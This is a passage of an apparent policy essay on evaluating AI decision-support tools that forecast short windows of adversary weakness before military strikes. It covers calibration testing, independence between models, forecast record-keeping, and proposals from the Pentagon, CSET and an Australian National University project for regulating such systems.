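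Testers can also write questions whose right answers they can calculate, such as the earlier example of three reports about a missile shortage. Starting from a 10% chance, three independent reports justify an estimate of 88%, but three reports that repeat one informant justify only 31%. A model that answers about 88% in both cases is counting the informant three times. Testers can omit a vital fact from other questions to see whether the model responds that it can't answer. Agencies can also test models on old cases from their files whose outcomes never became public, so those outcomes won't be in any model's training data.

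A second model is worth consulting only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of test questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions. If both are wrong on 15%, each model is wrong on three-quarters of the questions the other gets wrong, so the second model's agreement adds little evidence that the first is right. Staff should measure this overlap before they describe two models as independent sources. They should also give the second model the raw reports, because a summary by the first model would pass on that model's mistakes.

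### Keeping score when few windows exist

The best evidence would be a long record of window assessments and their outcomes, but serious windows are too rare for any government to build one, and a government that waits never learns whether a strike would have worked. Even after a strike, it may be unclear whether it worked. Friedman (2025) points out that the boundary between success and failure in national security is often subjective, which makes it harder to tell whether decision-makers were too optimistic. The 2026 attack on Iran killed the country's supreme leader but left its government in power, so a supporter and a critic of the attack could score the same forecast differently.

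Analysts can still score parts of an assessment. If the government decides not to attack Arden, they can check in June whether the missiles arrived, and they may eventually learn how many there were in March. Waiting therefore tests the claims that Arden is weak now and that the weakness will end. After a strike, analysts can't learn whether the weakness would have ended by itself, but they get one result against which to check the claims about the strike's success and the response to it. If a tool's predicted windows repeatedly last longer than it said they would, it is exaggerating urgency, and staff can discover this from cases in which the government did not attack.

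A record of the model's forecasts is useful only if staff save every forecast when the model makes it, along with the exact prompt, the model's version and a definition of what would count as right. The record must include forecasts that nobody used, or the tool's maker could later cite only the ones that came true. Human advisers should answer the same questions, because a somewhat overconfident model may still do better than the people it advises.

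### What the rules require in 2026

ODNI's standard applies to every analytic product of the American intelligence agencies, so an analyst who uses a model to write one still has to explain the product's uncertainty and describe the quality of its sources. But the standard doesn't mention AI, and because it binds intelligence agencies, it may not cover a military command's planning tool that ranks ways to attack.

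Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, has a large gap. It covers weapons that select or attack targets with some degree of autonomy, but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. In their view, officials have paid little attention to such software because they assume that a person who makes the final decision is exercising judgement, even though the software has already determined which options that person sees.

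They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems. A named person would be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped generate targets or recommend lethal force, and the systems would keep readable records of their reasoning. They also call for purchasing standards, better training and more testing, including under time pressure and in scenarios prone to escalation. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. They want more money for testing before that framework is ready.

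These proposals fit targeting better than the decision to start a war. The Pentagon can name a commander for "each engagement", but a forecast that a rival will recover by June might pass through four offices and influence a president without ever recommending lethal force. Records of a model's reasoning are also of limited use, because the doubts it writes down don't always affect its choices. A rule for assessments that an adversary is briefly vulnerable would have to cover the forecast itself and apply at every stage until it reaches the leader.

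CSET puts more of the responsibility on commanders. It recommends that they decide when and where their forces may use a system, and that operators train on its limits and, for lethal operations, pass an exam. It also recommends that units renew their certification regularly and that an officer in each unit record errors and near misses. Each renewal would be a good time to check the tool's forecast scores. A unit could lose permission to use a tool for strike planning if, for instance, fewer than 80% of the tool's 90% forecasts had come true over the past year. A shared log of near misses would also let other commands learn from cases like the false report about the Chinese ship.

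The Australian National University project deals most directly with the decision to go to war. Erskine warns that AI decision-support systems could add "unwarranted certainty" to judgements about whether a war is permissible, and wants leaders to be taught that the outputs are guesses based on data. Other members of the project make more specific proposals. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams suggest formal risk assessments, with agreed triggers for repeating them, and perhaps an independent regulator like those for nuclear power. Sarah Logan proposes a test site where agencies could try language models before buying them. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, would write contracts that let a defence ministry see a system's data, training and limitations, and would have allies act as adversaries to test how their systems interact.

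Deeks also advises states not to replace people with machines unless the machines are more accurate, because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. The rule is sensible for reading satellite images, where a ministry can count the mistakes. The ministry can't apply it to estimates of whether a strike will succeed, because neither the machine nor the general has a long enough record to show which is more accurate.
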